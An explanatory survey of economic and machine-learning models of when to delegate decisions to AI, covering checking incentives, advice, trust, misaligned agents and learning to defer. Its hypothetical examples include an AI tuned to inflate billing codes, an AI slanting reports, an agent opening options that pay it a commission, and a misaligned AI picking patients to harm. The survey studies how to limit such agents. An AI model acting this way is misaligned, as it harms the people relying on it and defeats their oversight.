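An employer who can see how much a worker checks, for instance from a log of the pages they opened, can pay for checking directly. Huang and colleagues add a reward of 0.2 per unit of checking effort. More workers then check, and fewer become less valuable to the employer than they were without AI. The last worker in the earlier table raises their effort to the maximum, and their value, net of the reward, rises from 7.05 to 7.21. But the worker with an *α* of 0.35 switches from working by hand to delegating and checking, and their value falls from 7.20 to 7.17.

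Paying for correct results is easier, because the employer doesn't have to observe effort, but it works less well as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) builds on an argument by Bastani and Cachon. In a simple version, effort *e* finds a share *e* of the AI's errors and costs the worker the equivalent of e²/2 in pay. If the worker gets a payment *B* for each correct result and the AI errs with probability *u*, the worker's best choice of effort is B × u. To have half the errors found, the employer must pay 5 per correct result when the AI errs 10% of the time, and 50 when it errs 1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of results, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer.

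Their solution is to plant known errors. If the employer puts one in 5% of tasks and pays 10 for each one the worker corrects, the worker's best effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, however accurate the AI is. The average bonus is only 0.25 per task. The planted errors have to look like the AI's real errors, or workers will learn to spot them and ignore the rest. Past AI errors that people have corrected are a good source, if the employer has enough of them.

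Less checking isn't always a problem, though. If the hospital's AI were right on 99% of records, unchecked errors would cost an average of 60 cents per record, so a $4 check would cost more than it saved. Planting errors makes sense when a rare error would be very harmful, as in a cancer diagnosis.

### Effort that adapts to the AI

A worker who can spend the saved time on other tasks has a further reason to check less. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model someone with a fixed number of hours and an unlimited supply of projects. Each project takes a setup time *t₀*. The AI then fails with probability *u*, and the worker spends time *t* on review, which repairs a failed attempt with probability 1 − e^(−t). The number of successful projects per unit of time is

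(1 − u × e^(−t)) / (t₀ + t)

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. A worker who knows *u* reviews less as the AI improves, and total output rises. A worker who overrates the AI may review too little.

In the model, the AI's failure rate falls exponentially with its scale, meaning the resources that went into it. Suppose setup takes 1 unit of time and a worker thinks the failure rate falls twice as fast as it does. When the AI's true success rate is 20%, this worker believes it is 36%, and when it is 29%, they believe it is 50% and stop reviewing altogether. Over 100 units of time, the expected number of successful projects is:

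| AI's true success rate | Worker judges the AI correctly | Worker overrates the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 32 |
| 20% | 36 | 34 |
| 29% | 38 | 29 |

The overconfident worker is less productive with the better AI than with no AI. This effect disappears as the AI improves further, because even unreviewed work then succeeds often enough. Workers who underrate the AI still gain from each improvement, but more slowly.

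In this model, the only loss from a failed project is time, so even a well-informed worker stops reviewing when the AI is right half the time. That may be fine for advertising slogans but would be reckless for medical records. The employer pays for the AI each time the worker starts a project, so it wants more review per project than the worker chooses. Qi and Wang suggest charging workers part of that cost to encourage them to take on fewer projects and review each one longer. They also suggest correcting workers' beliefs about the AI, but this can backfire with workers who underrate it, because the employer benefits from their extra caution.

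If people adjust their effort, whoever assigns the tasks has to anticipate it. *Who Should Do What?* (2025) treats this as a game. A coordinator sends each task to the AI, to the human or to the AI with human review, and the human decides how much effort to put in given the AI's accuracy. The solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice, and the options open to one side may depend on what the other chooses. In numerical experiments, this method improved overall performance under limits on accuracy and cost. The hospital would need to estimate how many errors the coder will find once she knows that the AI is usually right, which may be fewer than she found in a trial with a worse AI.

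### Checking compared with taking advice

A coder who checks the AI's codes starts from its answer and looks for errors. She could instead treat the answer as advice, combine it with what she already knows and decide for herself. Huang and colleagues' model allows checking only to repair AI errors, whereas advice can also turn a correct human decision into a wrong one.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the effect of advice into two parts:

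Reduction in expected loss = value of the AI's added information − loss from using it badly

The net benefit of AI advice equals how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from the advice on top of what the human knows, minus how far the human's actual decisions fall short of that ideal. This equation is exact for squared error and related measures of loss. Advice does harm whenever the shortfall is larger than the ideal gain.

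The added information can be worth much more than the AI's accuracy suggests. In one example, a disease affects 1 patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If one of them has flagged a patient and the other hasn't looked yet, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both have flagged the patient, relying on different evidence, it is 83.1%. A hospital that treats patients only when the probability is above 50% would therefore treat only those flagged by both.

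If the AI used only the same evidence as the doctor, its agreement adds no information, so the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes the AI's flag for independent confirmation would put the probability at 83.1% and treat a patient who is probably healthy. Amin and colleagues call this error correlation neglect. They measure the risk of this error by the overlap *λ*, the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has.

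They then work out the losses when the human estimates a quantity and always ignores the overlap. Let *τ₀* be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, and *τ_H* and *τ_A* the precision of the human's and the AI's evidence. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so it is higher for better evidence.) With T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, the expected squared errors are:

Human alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)

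Human with advice: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The last term is the penalty for overlap. If less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the human's, advice always improves on the human alone. Above one half, it helps only if *τ_A* exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), so weak AI advice makes the human worse. With *τ₀* and *τ_H* both at 1 and an overlap of 67%, the errors are:

| Precision of the AI's evidence | Human alone | Human with advice | AI alone | Best |
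|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.667 | Human alone |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.488 | 0.526 | Human with advice |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.463 | 0.435 | AI alone |

When the overlap is above 75%, the middle stage disappears, and the best choice switches directly from the human to the AI once the AI's evidence is better than the human's. Amin and colleagues conclude that AI acting alone eventually becomes the best choice if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This conclusion depends on people never learning to allow for the overlap, because an ideal decision-maker who shared only part of the AI's evidence would always add something.

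They recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss instead of what they already know, and designing interfaces that separate new evidence from old. Either change would widen the range in which advice is best. The model doesn't account for the human's time, and including it would narrow that range. At a precision of 0.9, advice beats the AI alone by 0.038, so if the human's time is worth more than that per case, the AI should already decide alone at that precision.

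## Delegating to an AI with different beliefs or aims

So far, the hospital's AI has entered wrong codes only by mistake. Suppose instead that its supplier earns a share of what the hospital bills and has tuned the AI to favour codes that pay more. The AI identifies the right code for 95% of records, but on 15% of those it enters a more expensive code instead. The probability that it enters the right code is therefore 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81. This is above the delegation threshold of 0.75, so the hospital should still delegate. Delegating costs $11.55 per record, compared with $15 for the coder.

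The threshold formula can account for this conflict because the hospital knows how often it leads to a wrong code and what each wrong code costs. If an inflated code risked an audit and cost $200 on average, delegating would cost $31.50 per record, and the coder should do the work. The problem is harder when the delegator doesn't know what the AI will do with its authority or which decisions it will face.

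### Trading information against bias

Economists studied this problem in firms, where a subordinate often knows more than the boss but wants something slightly different. Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever has the relevant information. A boss who hands over formal authority gets better-informed decisions, but those decisions also serve the subordinate's interests.

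In an invented example, a hospital must decide how many nurses to schedule for tomorrow. The number it needs is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 40, and the loss is the square of the gap between the number scheduled and the number needed. Without more information, the hospital should schedule 30, for an average loss of 33.3. An AI can work out the exact need, but its settings make it schedule two nurses too many. Delegating then costs 2² = 4 every day. In general, delegating beats deciding alone when

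bias² < variance of what the delegator doesn't know

so the hospital should delegate as long as the AI's bias is below about 5.8 nurses.

The hospital could also ask the AI for the number and then decide. Dessein (2002) compared this with delegating. An agent that wants two extra nurses gains by exaggerating the need, and a boss who expects this will discount the report. The most informative report the hospital could believe is whether the need is below or above 26, and it would then schedule 23 or 33 nurses. (If the need is exactly 26, the AI's target is 28, which is equally far from both, so the AI gains nothing by misreporting.) The average loss is 12.3, which is lower than the loss from deciding alone but three times the loss from delegating. Dessein concluded that delegating is better than asking for a report unless the conflict is large relative to the boss's uncertainty.

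This argument for delegating assumes that the AI slants its reports strategically. If its developer has trained it to report honestly how many nurses are needed, even though it would schedule too many, the hospital should ask it for the number and make the schedule itself.

### Authority and effort

Authority also affects how hard people look for information. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to an organisation that can give the final say to an employee or to an AI. The AI shares the organisation's aims, while the employee's aims differ slightly.

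Suppose a purchasing manager and an AI both look for a supplier. The organisation gains 1 from its best supplier and 0.9 from the manager's favourite. The manager gains 0.8 from her favourite and 0.4 from the organisation's best. The AI finds the organisation's best supplier with probability *E*. The manager finds her favourite with probability *e*, at a personal cost of e²/2. Whoever has the final say uses their own find if they have one, and otherwise accepts the other's. The organisation's expected gain is

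Manager has the final say: 0.9e + (1 − e)E

AI has the final say: E + (1 − E) × 0.9e

The manager's best effort is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5E) if she has the final say and 0.8 × (1 − E) if she doesn't, because her search is then useful only when the AI finds nothing. This gives:

| AI finds the best supplier | Manager has the final say | AI has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 20% of the time | 0.70 | 0.66 |
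| 50% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.91 |

If the manager's effort stayed the same, the AI should always have the final say, since its choices suit the organisation better than hers. In the middle rows, the manager should have the final say only because it leads her to put more effort into searching. The organisation also does worse in the second row than in the first, so a weak AI can be worse for it than no AI.

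Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, or even one biased towards options the employee dislikes, so that the employee keeps searching. That seems a wasteful way to keep people attentive. Planting errors for people to catch, as Yin and colleagues propose, would probably keep them attentive with less waste, at least where the employer can tell whether someone has caught an error.

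### Total trust

A general-purpose assistant may face decisions its user didn't foresee. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) work out when it is rational to let someone else decide for you, whatever the decision. They assume that both parties want the same outcomes and differ only in their beliefs.

Let *X* be any uncertain quantity, such as the profit from an investment. E_A(X) is the agent's expectation of *X*, which the delegator doesn't know in advance, and E_D is the delegator's own expectation. The delegator *totally trusts* the agent if, for every quantity *X* and every number *t*,

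E_D[X | E_A(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

In words, if she learned that the agent expects at least *t*, she would expect at least *t* too. Dorst and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when, in every possible decision, she expects delegating to do at least as well as any option she could pick herself.

A single failure of trust is enough to rule out universal delegation. Suppose an AI expects an investment to return either $100 or $50, and the delegator thinks that when the AI expects $100, the true average is $90. If the choice is between the investment and a certain $99, the AI will invest whenever it expects $100 and take the $99 otherwise. Since the delegator thinks those investments return only $90 on average, the delegator expects to do better by always taking the $99.

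Herrmann and colleagues give a small example in which total trust holds. There are two states, *a* and *b*, and the delegator thinks each is 50% likely. A correct guess wins 1 and a wrong guess loses 1, so guessing alone is worth 0 on average. If *a* is true, the AI gives it a probability of 80%, and if *b* is true, the AI gives it 90%. The AI therefore always favours the true state, so delegating is worth 1.

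To check the condition, let *X* be the payoff from guessing *a*. The AI's expectation of *X* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in state *a* and 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 in state *b*. If the delegator learns that the AI expects at least 0.6, she knows the state is *a* and expects 1, which is more than 0.6. If the AI instead gave the true state a probability of only 20%, an expectation of 0.6 would mean that the state is *b* and that guessing *a* loses 1, so trust would fail and delegating would be worth −1.

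A delegator can totally trust an agent without adopting its probabilities. In the first version of the example, a delegator who hears that the AI gives *a* a probability of 80% should be certain of *a*. An older principle, Reflection, requires her to move to exactly 80%, so she violates it even though delegating is clearly right. A popular replacement, New Reflection, has her adopt the probabilities the agent would have if it learned what its own probabilities were. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. The AI that always favours the wrong state satisfies New Reflection, because it would learn the true state if it learned its own probabilities.

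They also prove that total trust is equivalent to expecting the agent's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. This condition is hard to meet for every topic at once. Even if an AI is better than its user at medicine, law and tax, the condition could fail because she thinks it is overconfident on one other subject.

### When the aims differ too

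Herrmann and colleagues extend the result to an agent whose values may differ from the delegator's. Let *u* be the delegator's utility, *v* the agent's, and *T* the fact that the agent has the particular beliefs and values it does. Delegating every decision is rational only if, for any two actions *a* and *b*,

E_D[u(a) | T] > E_D[u(b) | T] implies E_A[v(a)] > E_A[v(b)]

If the delegator would prefer *a* after learning everything about the agent's beliefs and values, the agent must prefer *a* too. The theorem assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible decisions is very rich. The result depends heavily on the second assumption, because if the two parties would disagree about even one pair of actions, a rich enough range contains a decision between those two, and the delegator loses by delegating it.

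This is why universal delegation needs near-perfect alignment, while delegating a narrower range of decisions can allow a lot of disagreement. In the paper's example, the only decisions are bets that pay $1 if it rains. The delegator thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will estimate either 60% or 40%, and the delegator considers it far too cautious because she believes that it always rains when the estimate is 60% and never when it is 40%.

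If the bet costs 50 cents, the delegator gains nothing on average by deciding alone. The agent would buy the bet at 60% and refuse it at 40%, for an average gain of 25 cents. If the bet costs 90 cents, the agent would refuse it in both cases, as would the delegator on her own. Delegating is at least as good as deciding alone at any price.

She could do better still by asking for the forecast and then deciding. On hearing 60%, she would pay 90 cents for a bet she is sure to win. An essay on *local trust* makes the same point about a forecaster who is slightly overconfident. When the forecaster says rain is 75% likely, her listener concludes that it is 70% likely. For any bet on rain, the listener should still prefer the forecaster's probabilities to her own initial ones, but combining the two is better. For example, the forecaster would buy a bet on rain that costs 72 cents, while the listener,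 having heard the forecast, would decline it.

### The box that Bob can partly see

To compare agents over a range of decisions, Herrmann and colleagues treat each decision as a gamble that one can accept or turn down. They define two scores:

- the loss *L* is the average size of the mistakes, counting both bad gambles accepted and good gambles turned down;
- the gain *G* is the average payoff from good gambles accepted.

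If both parties would face the same gambles, the delegator should hand them over when the agent's *L* is no higher than her own.

In the paper's first example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get 0. The average is 2, so she always opens it if she decides alone. Bob can rule out one of the two values that aren't in the box before he decides. But his payoff from opening it differs from hers by +4 or −3, with equal probability, and he decides by his own payoff.

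There are twelve equally likely combinations of the value in the box, the value Bob rules out and his bias. Bob opens the box in eight of them: twice when it contains −5, three times when it contains 3 and three times when it contains 8. Alice's expected payoff from delegating is therefore

(2 × (−5) + 3 × 3 + 3 × 8)/12 = 23/12 ≈ 1.92

which is slightly less than the 2.0 she gets alone. The two losses, 21/12 for Bob and 20/12 for Alice, differ by the same 1/12.

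Alice would gain by delegating to Bob if he were unbiased. He would leave the box closed after ruling out 8, because the remaining values, −5 and 3, average −1, and he would open it otherwise. Alice would then get 14/6, or about 2.33, on average. With a bias of +4, Bob opens the box whatever he learns, so his information doesn't affect the decision. With a bias of −3, he opens it only after ruling out −5, and Alice gets about 1.83 on average.

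Any bias between −1.5 and +1 would leave all of Bob's decisions unchanged, so delegating would still be worth 2.33. In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) reaches a similar condition in a model where a decision-maker either acts on an algorithm's prediction or delegates to a person with private information. Delegating is best exactly when the decision-maker would make the same yes-or-no decision as that person, given the same information. In both models, even a large difference in values doesn't matter unless it changes a decision.

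### Why the net score can mislead

Herrmann and colleagues also define a net score, *L* − *G*, where lower is better. In the box example, their July 2026 version gives Bob a gain of 32/12 and a net score of −0.92. The printed sum leaves out two of the twelve cases, one with a 3 and one with an 8. Including them gives a gain of 43/12 and a net score of −1.83. Alice's score of −2.0 is still lower, so the advice not to delegate holds, but by a much smaller margin than in the printed figures.

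The net score also differs from the expected payoff in more than its sign. Someone who turns down a gamble worth 3 ends up with 0, but the net score counts the missed gain as a loss of 3. This difference can reverse the advice, as it does in the paper's second example. The box now contains −400, 25, 100 or 225, which averages −12.50, so Alice never opens it. Bob again rules out one value, and he judges amounts by their square roots, so a loss of 400 counts as −20 and a gain of 225 as +15. He charges a fixed fee of $50.

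Delegating to Bob leaves Alice $27.08 worse off on average than never opening the box, because his decisions earn her only $22.92 before the $50 fee. The paper nevertheless concludes that she should delegate, and gives net scores of −700/12 for Bob and −150/12 for Alice. The square root shrinks large losses as well as large gains, and Bob opens the box in one case where it contains −400. This contradicts the paper's claim that he is risk-averse and so protects Alice from the large loss. If Bob shared Alice's values, he would open the box only after ruling out −400, and his decisions would be worth $29.17 to her, which is still less than the fee. If the fee were $10, delegating to the misaligned Bob would make sense.

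### Reach

An AI agent may also face different decisions than its user would. Herrmann and colleagues define an agent's *reach* as the set of decisions it can get to. For example, an agent might automatically conduct high-stakes negotiations that no human would have entered.

In the third example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values. Alice can access three boxes with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67, and she opens the first two. If she is equally likely to face each box, her expected payoff is 0.67. Bob can access the same three boxes and two more, worth 2.5 and 5. His expected payoff is (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.9, although he decides no better than she does.

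Alice would gain even if Bob kept up to 1.23 per decision for himself. She could even sensibly delegate to someone trying to harm her, if his worst option were better for her than her best one. But reach can also make delegation worse. Suppose the fifth box always cost Alice 5 and paid Bob a commission for opening it. Delegating would then be worth −0.1 on average, even though Bob still handled the other four boxes exactly as she wanted.

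The third example also uses the net score, which gives the right answer there (−1.57 for Bob against −0.11 for Alice). Comparing expected payoffs is simpler and works whether or not the two parties face the same decisions. In practice, the difficulty is listing what the agent could do. A hospital can test a coding AI on old records, but they contain no examples of options that only the AI would have. When mistakes do little harm, people can learn by trial which of the two does better.

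### Limiting an AI whose aims are unknown

Unlike the earlier models, *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) doesn't require even a rough probability for each kind of misalignment. The designer chooses according to a weighted average of the best case, in which the AI is aligned and the facts are favourable, and the worst case, in which the AI works against the designer and the facts are unfavourable. The designer can limit the damage by fixing how many people in each group the AI must treat, or by restricting what information it gets about them.

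Suppose a treatment would help 24 of 80 patients and harm the other 56 by the same amount. Without an AI, the hospital should treat nobody. If the hospital gives an AI full records and tells it to treat 24 patients, an aligned AI could pick the 24 whom the treatment helps, for a payoff of +24, while a misaligned one could pick 24 whom it harms, for a payoff of −24. The hospital should use the AI only if it gives the worst case less than half the weight in its decision.

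Now suppose the hospital restricts the records. The AI can identify 10 patients whom the treatment will certainly help, but it can't distinguish among the other 70, who each have a 20% chance of benefiting. It must treat 10 patients. An aligned AI treats the 10 it can identify, for a payoff of 10. The worst a misaligned AI can do is treat 10 of the other 70, which helps two and harms eight on average, for a payoff of −6. A hospital that puts 60% of the weight on the worst case would accept the AI with restricted records but reject it with full records.

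Fudenberg and Liang prove that this asymmetry is generally best. Where a treatment is unlikely to help, the designer can let the AI see conclusive evidence that it will help someone, but may want to withhold conclusive evidence that it will do harm. Where a treatment is likely to help, the reverse holds. A cautious designer should also use the AI only for groups in which the treatment is about as likely to help as to harm, because the designer's own knowledge is least useful there.

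The hospital can easily audit the number of patients treated, but it is harder to guarantee the limit on the AI's information. A capable AI could find signs of harm in clinical notes that the hospital thought were uninformative, which would make the worst case worse than the hospital had calculated.

### What people assume about an AI's choices

All these rules use the delegator's beliefs about the AI, which can be systematically wrong. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) studies decisions with no single right answer, such as how much to give to charity. In its model, a person's best action is ω + θ, where ω depends on the situation, such as how effective the charity is, and θ is the difference between the person's taste and the average person's. The loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the best action.

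The person can research the situation at a cost *c* and then choose perfectly. She can act on her taste alone, which costs her the variance of ω, written σ². Or she can delegate to an AI that knows the situation but not her taste and chooses ω + b, where *b* is its bias. If the bias averages zero across situations, she should delegate when

average of b² + θ² < the smaller of σ² and c

People with unusual preferences should delegate less because of the θ² term. The AI gives everyone the same answer, which suits the average person best. Suppose the average of b² is 1, σ² is 9, and doing the research loses a person 4. Someone with θ = 0 loses 1 by delegating, so they should delegate. Someone with θ = 3 loses 10 by delegating, so they should do the research.

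People may misjudge both terms of the loss from delegating. In the model, a person believes the AI will choose ω + *r*b + *ρ*θ. If *r* is below 1, she underestimates how far the AI departs from people in general, and if *ρ* is above 0, she assumes it partly shares her taste. Her perceived loss is then *r*² × (average of b²) + (1 − *ρ*)²θ², which is too low, so she delegates too much.

To measure *r* and *ρ*, He and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States in January 2025. The participants first made nine choices for real money, about risk, waiting, sharing and strategy. They then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot that had instructions to decide for a human user, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10%. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, although the participants didn't know which model it was. These are some of the averages:

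| Decision | Participants' own choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100 (35% chance to triple them) | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200 (50% chance of 2.5 times as many) | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, but the stranger gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

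In every task, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. On a scale that estimates *r*, where 0 means predicting the human average and 1 means predicting the AI correctly, the average predictions ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. The differences between the AI's choices and people's also followed no simple pattern that predictors could have corrected for. The AI was more cautious than people in the first bet and bolder in the second, and it gave more to strangers but cooperated far less.

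Participants also expected the AI to resemble them personally. For each extra token someone bet or gave away, their prediction for the AI rose by 0.35 to 0.49 tokens, a slope that estimates *ρ*. People who had given more in the other sharing tasks also predicted more generosity from the AI in a sharing task they hadn't seen, so they weren't just repeating earlier answers. Frequent AI users did not predict the AI's choices any better. Another 300 people instead predicted other participants' choices. They projected their own tastes about as strongly, but their average predictions were far more accurate.

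With the middle estimates from the experiment, *r* = 0.15 and *ρ* = 0.4, a person with θ = 3 expects to lose about 3.3 by delegating. That is less than the 4 she would lose by doing the research, so she delegates, and actually loses 10. Someone with θ = 4 expects to lose 5.8 by delegating, so she does the research and loses only 4. The person with the more unusual taste ends up better off because she sees enough of the mismatch to choose research.

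Reducing an AI's bias can also harm a person who underestimates that bias. Suppose a person with average taste believes the AI's bias is half its true size, and research isn't worthwhile for her. If the true bias is 6.2, she expects to lose 3.1² = 9.6 by delegating. She loses only 9 by acting on her taste alone, so she doesn't delegate. If developers reduce the bias to 5.8, she expects to lose 2.9² = 8.4, so she delegates and actually loses 5.8² = 33.6.

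The experiment measured predictions, not delegation, so the losses from delegating are calculated from the formal model. GPT-4o is also old, and newer AI models may make choices closer to what people expect. He and colleagues think the personal kind of projection is more likely to last, because people with different tastes can't all be right about one AI that gives everyone the same answer. An AI that knew its user's preferences would reduce the problem, but only for the preferences it knew. Showing users some of the AI's choices before they delegate might also help, but the experiment didn't test this because participants got no feedback.

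## Learning from records which cases to hand over

Participants in He and colleagues' experiment had to guess what an AI would choose. A hospital can do better if its old records show which code the coder chose and which code was right. A program can learn from these records which cases to leave to the AI and which to pass to the coder, a method researchers call *learning to defer*.

### The loss and the best rule

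Learning to defer involves two functions. The predictor, *h*, picks an answer for each case *x*. The second function, *r*, chooses who decides: if r(x) = 0, the AI's answer stands, and if r(x) = 1, the case goes to the human. Let *m* be the human's decision on a past case and *y* the right answer. In the formulation of Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, with the human cost included, the loss on that case is

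(1 − r(x)) × [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × ([m ≠ y] + c/L)

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. One error counts as 1, so the human cost *c* appears as a fraction of the error cost *L*. The aim is to minimize the average loss over all cases.

Let p(x) be the probability of the most likely answer and a(x) the human's probability of being right. The lowest expected loss is 1 − p(x) if the AI decides and 1 − a(x) + c/L if the human does, so the case should go to the human when

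a(x) − c/L > p(x)

This is the delegation threshold again, except that both parties' chances of being right can now differ from record to record.

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, which generalises Chow's approach. Chow's is the special case where the human's loss is the same on every case. They tested learning to defer on data about whether criminal defendants reoffend, using a second program in place of the human. This stand-in had information that the model lacked, but the researchers flipped 30% of its decisions about younger defendants. That made it less accurate overall than the model, yet combining the two gave the best results. The trained system handed over more of the cases with older defendants, where the stand-in was reliable, and fewer of those with younger ones.

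### Why train the two functions together

A simpler approach is to train the most accurate AI possible, separately estimate where humans err, and compare their likely errors with the AI's, as *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* did with images. With unlimited data and a flexible enough AI, this approach loses no accuracy, because the best answer to any one case doesn't depend on who handles the others. But if the AI can't be accurate on every case, its training should prioritize the cases it will keep.

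Suppose 60 of the hospital's records come from surgery and 40 from an outpatient clinic. The hospital can train either of two simple AIs:

| | Right on surgical records | Right on clinic records | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 95% | 70% | 85% |
| Most accurate AI | 70% | 80% | 74% |
| Specialised AI | 40% | 95% | 62% |

With either AI, the coder should take the surgical records, at $15 each, and the AI should take the clinic records. The total cost is 60 × 15 + 40 × 12 = $1,380 with the more accurate AI and 60 × 15 + 40 × 3 = $1,020 with the specialised one. But if the coder is ill and the AI has to handle all 100 records, the specialised AI would cost the hospital $2,280, compared with $1,560 for the more accurate one.

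Mozannar and Sontag simulated 200 datasets with two such groups. The AI could only draw a linear boundary between the classes, and the human already used the best rule for one group. Joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only after the researchers adjusted the loss so that the AI stopped learning the right answers to cases the human got right.

Joint training also helped when data was scarce. With 2,000 training images, it reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training. On a larger set of tweets, the two methods were about equally accurate, so an organisation with plenty of data may gain little. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) later gave the first theoretical analysis of what an AI gains from being trained to compensate for the human's weaknesses. It also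 introduced ways to choose which cases to show the human, so that training needs fewer human decisions.

### Replacing the true loss

Most learning algorithms make many small changes to a model, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The true loss counts errors, so a tiny change usually leaves it the same and occasionally makes it jump, which gives the algorithm no slope to follow.

*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) considers a linear classifier *h* and a linear rule *r* that chooses who decides each case. It proves that even when some such pair makes no errors, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless NP = RP. That equality would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems thought to be hard. The paper also gives an exact method, but it can handle only moderately large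 problems.

Researchers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the true one. In Mozannar and Sontag's version, the model gives a score to every possible answer and one more to deferring, then converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If *q_y* is the share of the right answer and *q_d* the share of deferring, the surrogate loss is

−log q_y − [m = y] × log q_d

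The first term is low when the right answer has a large share. The second term applies only to cases the human got right and is low when deferring has a large share. The system then chooses whichever option has the largest share.

For cases that look like *x*, the expected surrogate loss is lowest when deferring has the share a(x)/(1 + a(x)) and the most likely answer has the share p(x)/(1 + a(x)). The denominators are equal, so the system defers exactly when a(x) > p(x), which is the best rule when there is no human cost. For example, if the AI's best code is 70% likely to be right and the coder is 95% likely to be right, the AI's code has a share of 0.36 and deferring has a share of 0.49, so the system defers. A more general version of the surrogate includes the human cost.

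A surrogate is *consistent* if minimizing it also minimizes the true loss. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent and that the loss from Madras and colleagues, when extended to more than two classes, is not. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's image tests, a system trained with the older loss learned never to defer.

Consistency assumes that the model can represent any function, so it guarantees little for a simple AI like the one in the surgery and clinic example. *Realizable consistency* means that if some pair in a limited family of models makes no errors, minimising the surrogate finds such a pair. Mozannar and colleagues showed that earlier surrogates lack this property and introduced one that has it, but they left open whether theirs was also consistent in the first sense.

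Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) report that they settled this question in 2024 with a family of surrogates that has both properties. Their 2025 work extends the guarantees to several experts and bounds how far the true loss can be from its best value when training stops before the surrogate reaches its minimum, as it does in practice. Real records almost never allow an error-free pair, but a surrogate that fails even when one exists is hard to trust on messier data. Realizable consistency is therefore best seen as a minimum requirement.

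### Several experts

With several experts, the best rule is to divide each expert's cost by the cost of an error and subtract the result from that expert's chance of being right. The expert with the highest net figure takes the record, unless no figure exceeds the AI's chance of being right, in which case the AI takes it. Suppose an error costs $60 and the AI is 70% likely to be right on a record. A junior coder is 85% likely to be right and costs $6, and a senior coder is 92% likely to be right and costs $12. The net figures are 0.75 for the junior coder and 0.72 for the senior coder, so the junior coder should take the record.

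Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, show that a surrogate for learning this rule can be consistent and still train badly. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate adds a term for each expert who got the case right, so a case carries more weight in training when more experts get it right. With ten coders, a record that all of them get right counts eleven times as much as one that all of them get wrong. Training therefore concentrates on the records where the hospital least needs the AI.

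One proposed fix rewards only the expert with the highest current score among those who were right, but this lowers the scores of the others who were right. A specialist in rare diseases could lose out to a generalist just because the generalist started with a slightly higher score.

Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate the probability of each answer and, separately, each expert's chance of being right. In tests on images of clothing, this method beat the extended Mozannar–Sontag surrogate in all 36 matched comparisons. However, the AI's own part of the loss no longer depends on what the experts get right, so training doesn't push the AI to specialise as the clinic AI did. This matters little for a large model with plenty of data, but a small model may do better if it specialises.

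### Experts who change

All these methods treat a(x) as fixed over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. If accuracy depends on the time *t*, the best rule compares p(x) with a(x, t), so the same scan might go to the radiologist at 8 a.m. but stay with the AI at 11 a.m.

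Mou and colleagues give the system a memory of whether the expert was right on recent cases and train it on sequences of cases. The table compares this method with ordinary learning to defer. For X-rays, the measure is AUROC, the chance that the system gives a higher score to a random patient with a condition than to one without it.

| Task and simulated expert | Ordinary | With memory |
|---|---|---|
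| Everyday images, accuracy drops sharply late in the session | 90.38% | 93.70% |
| Chest X-rays, general patients | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency patients | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Abusive tweets, accuracy declines steadily | 90.70% | 92.05% |

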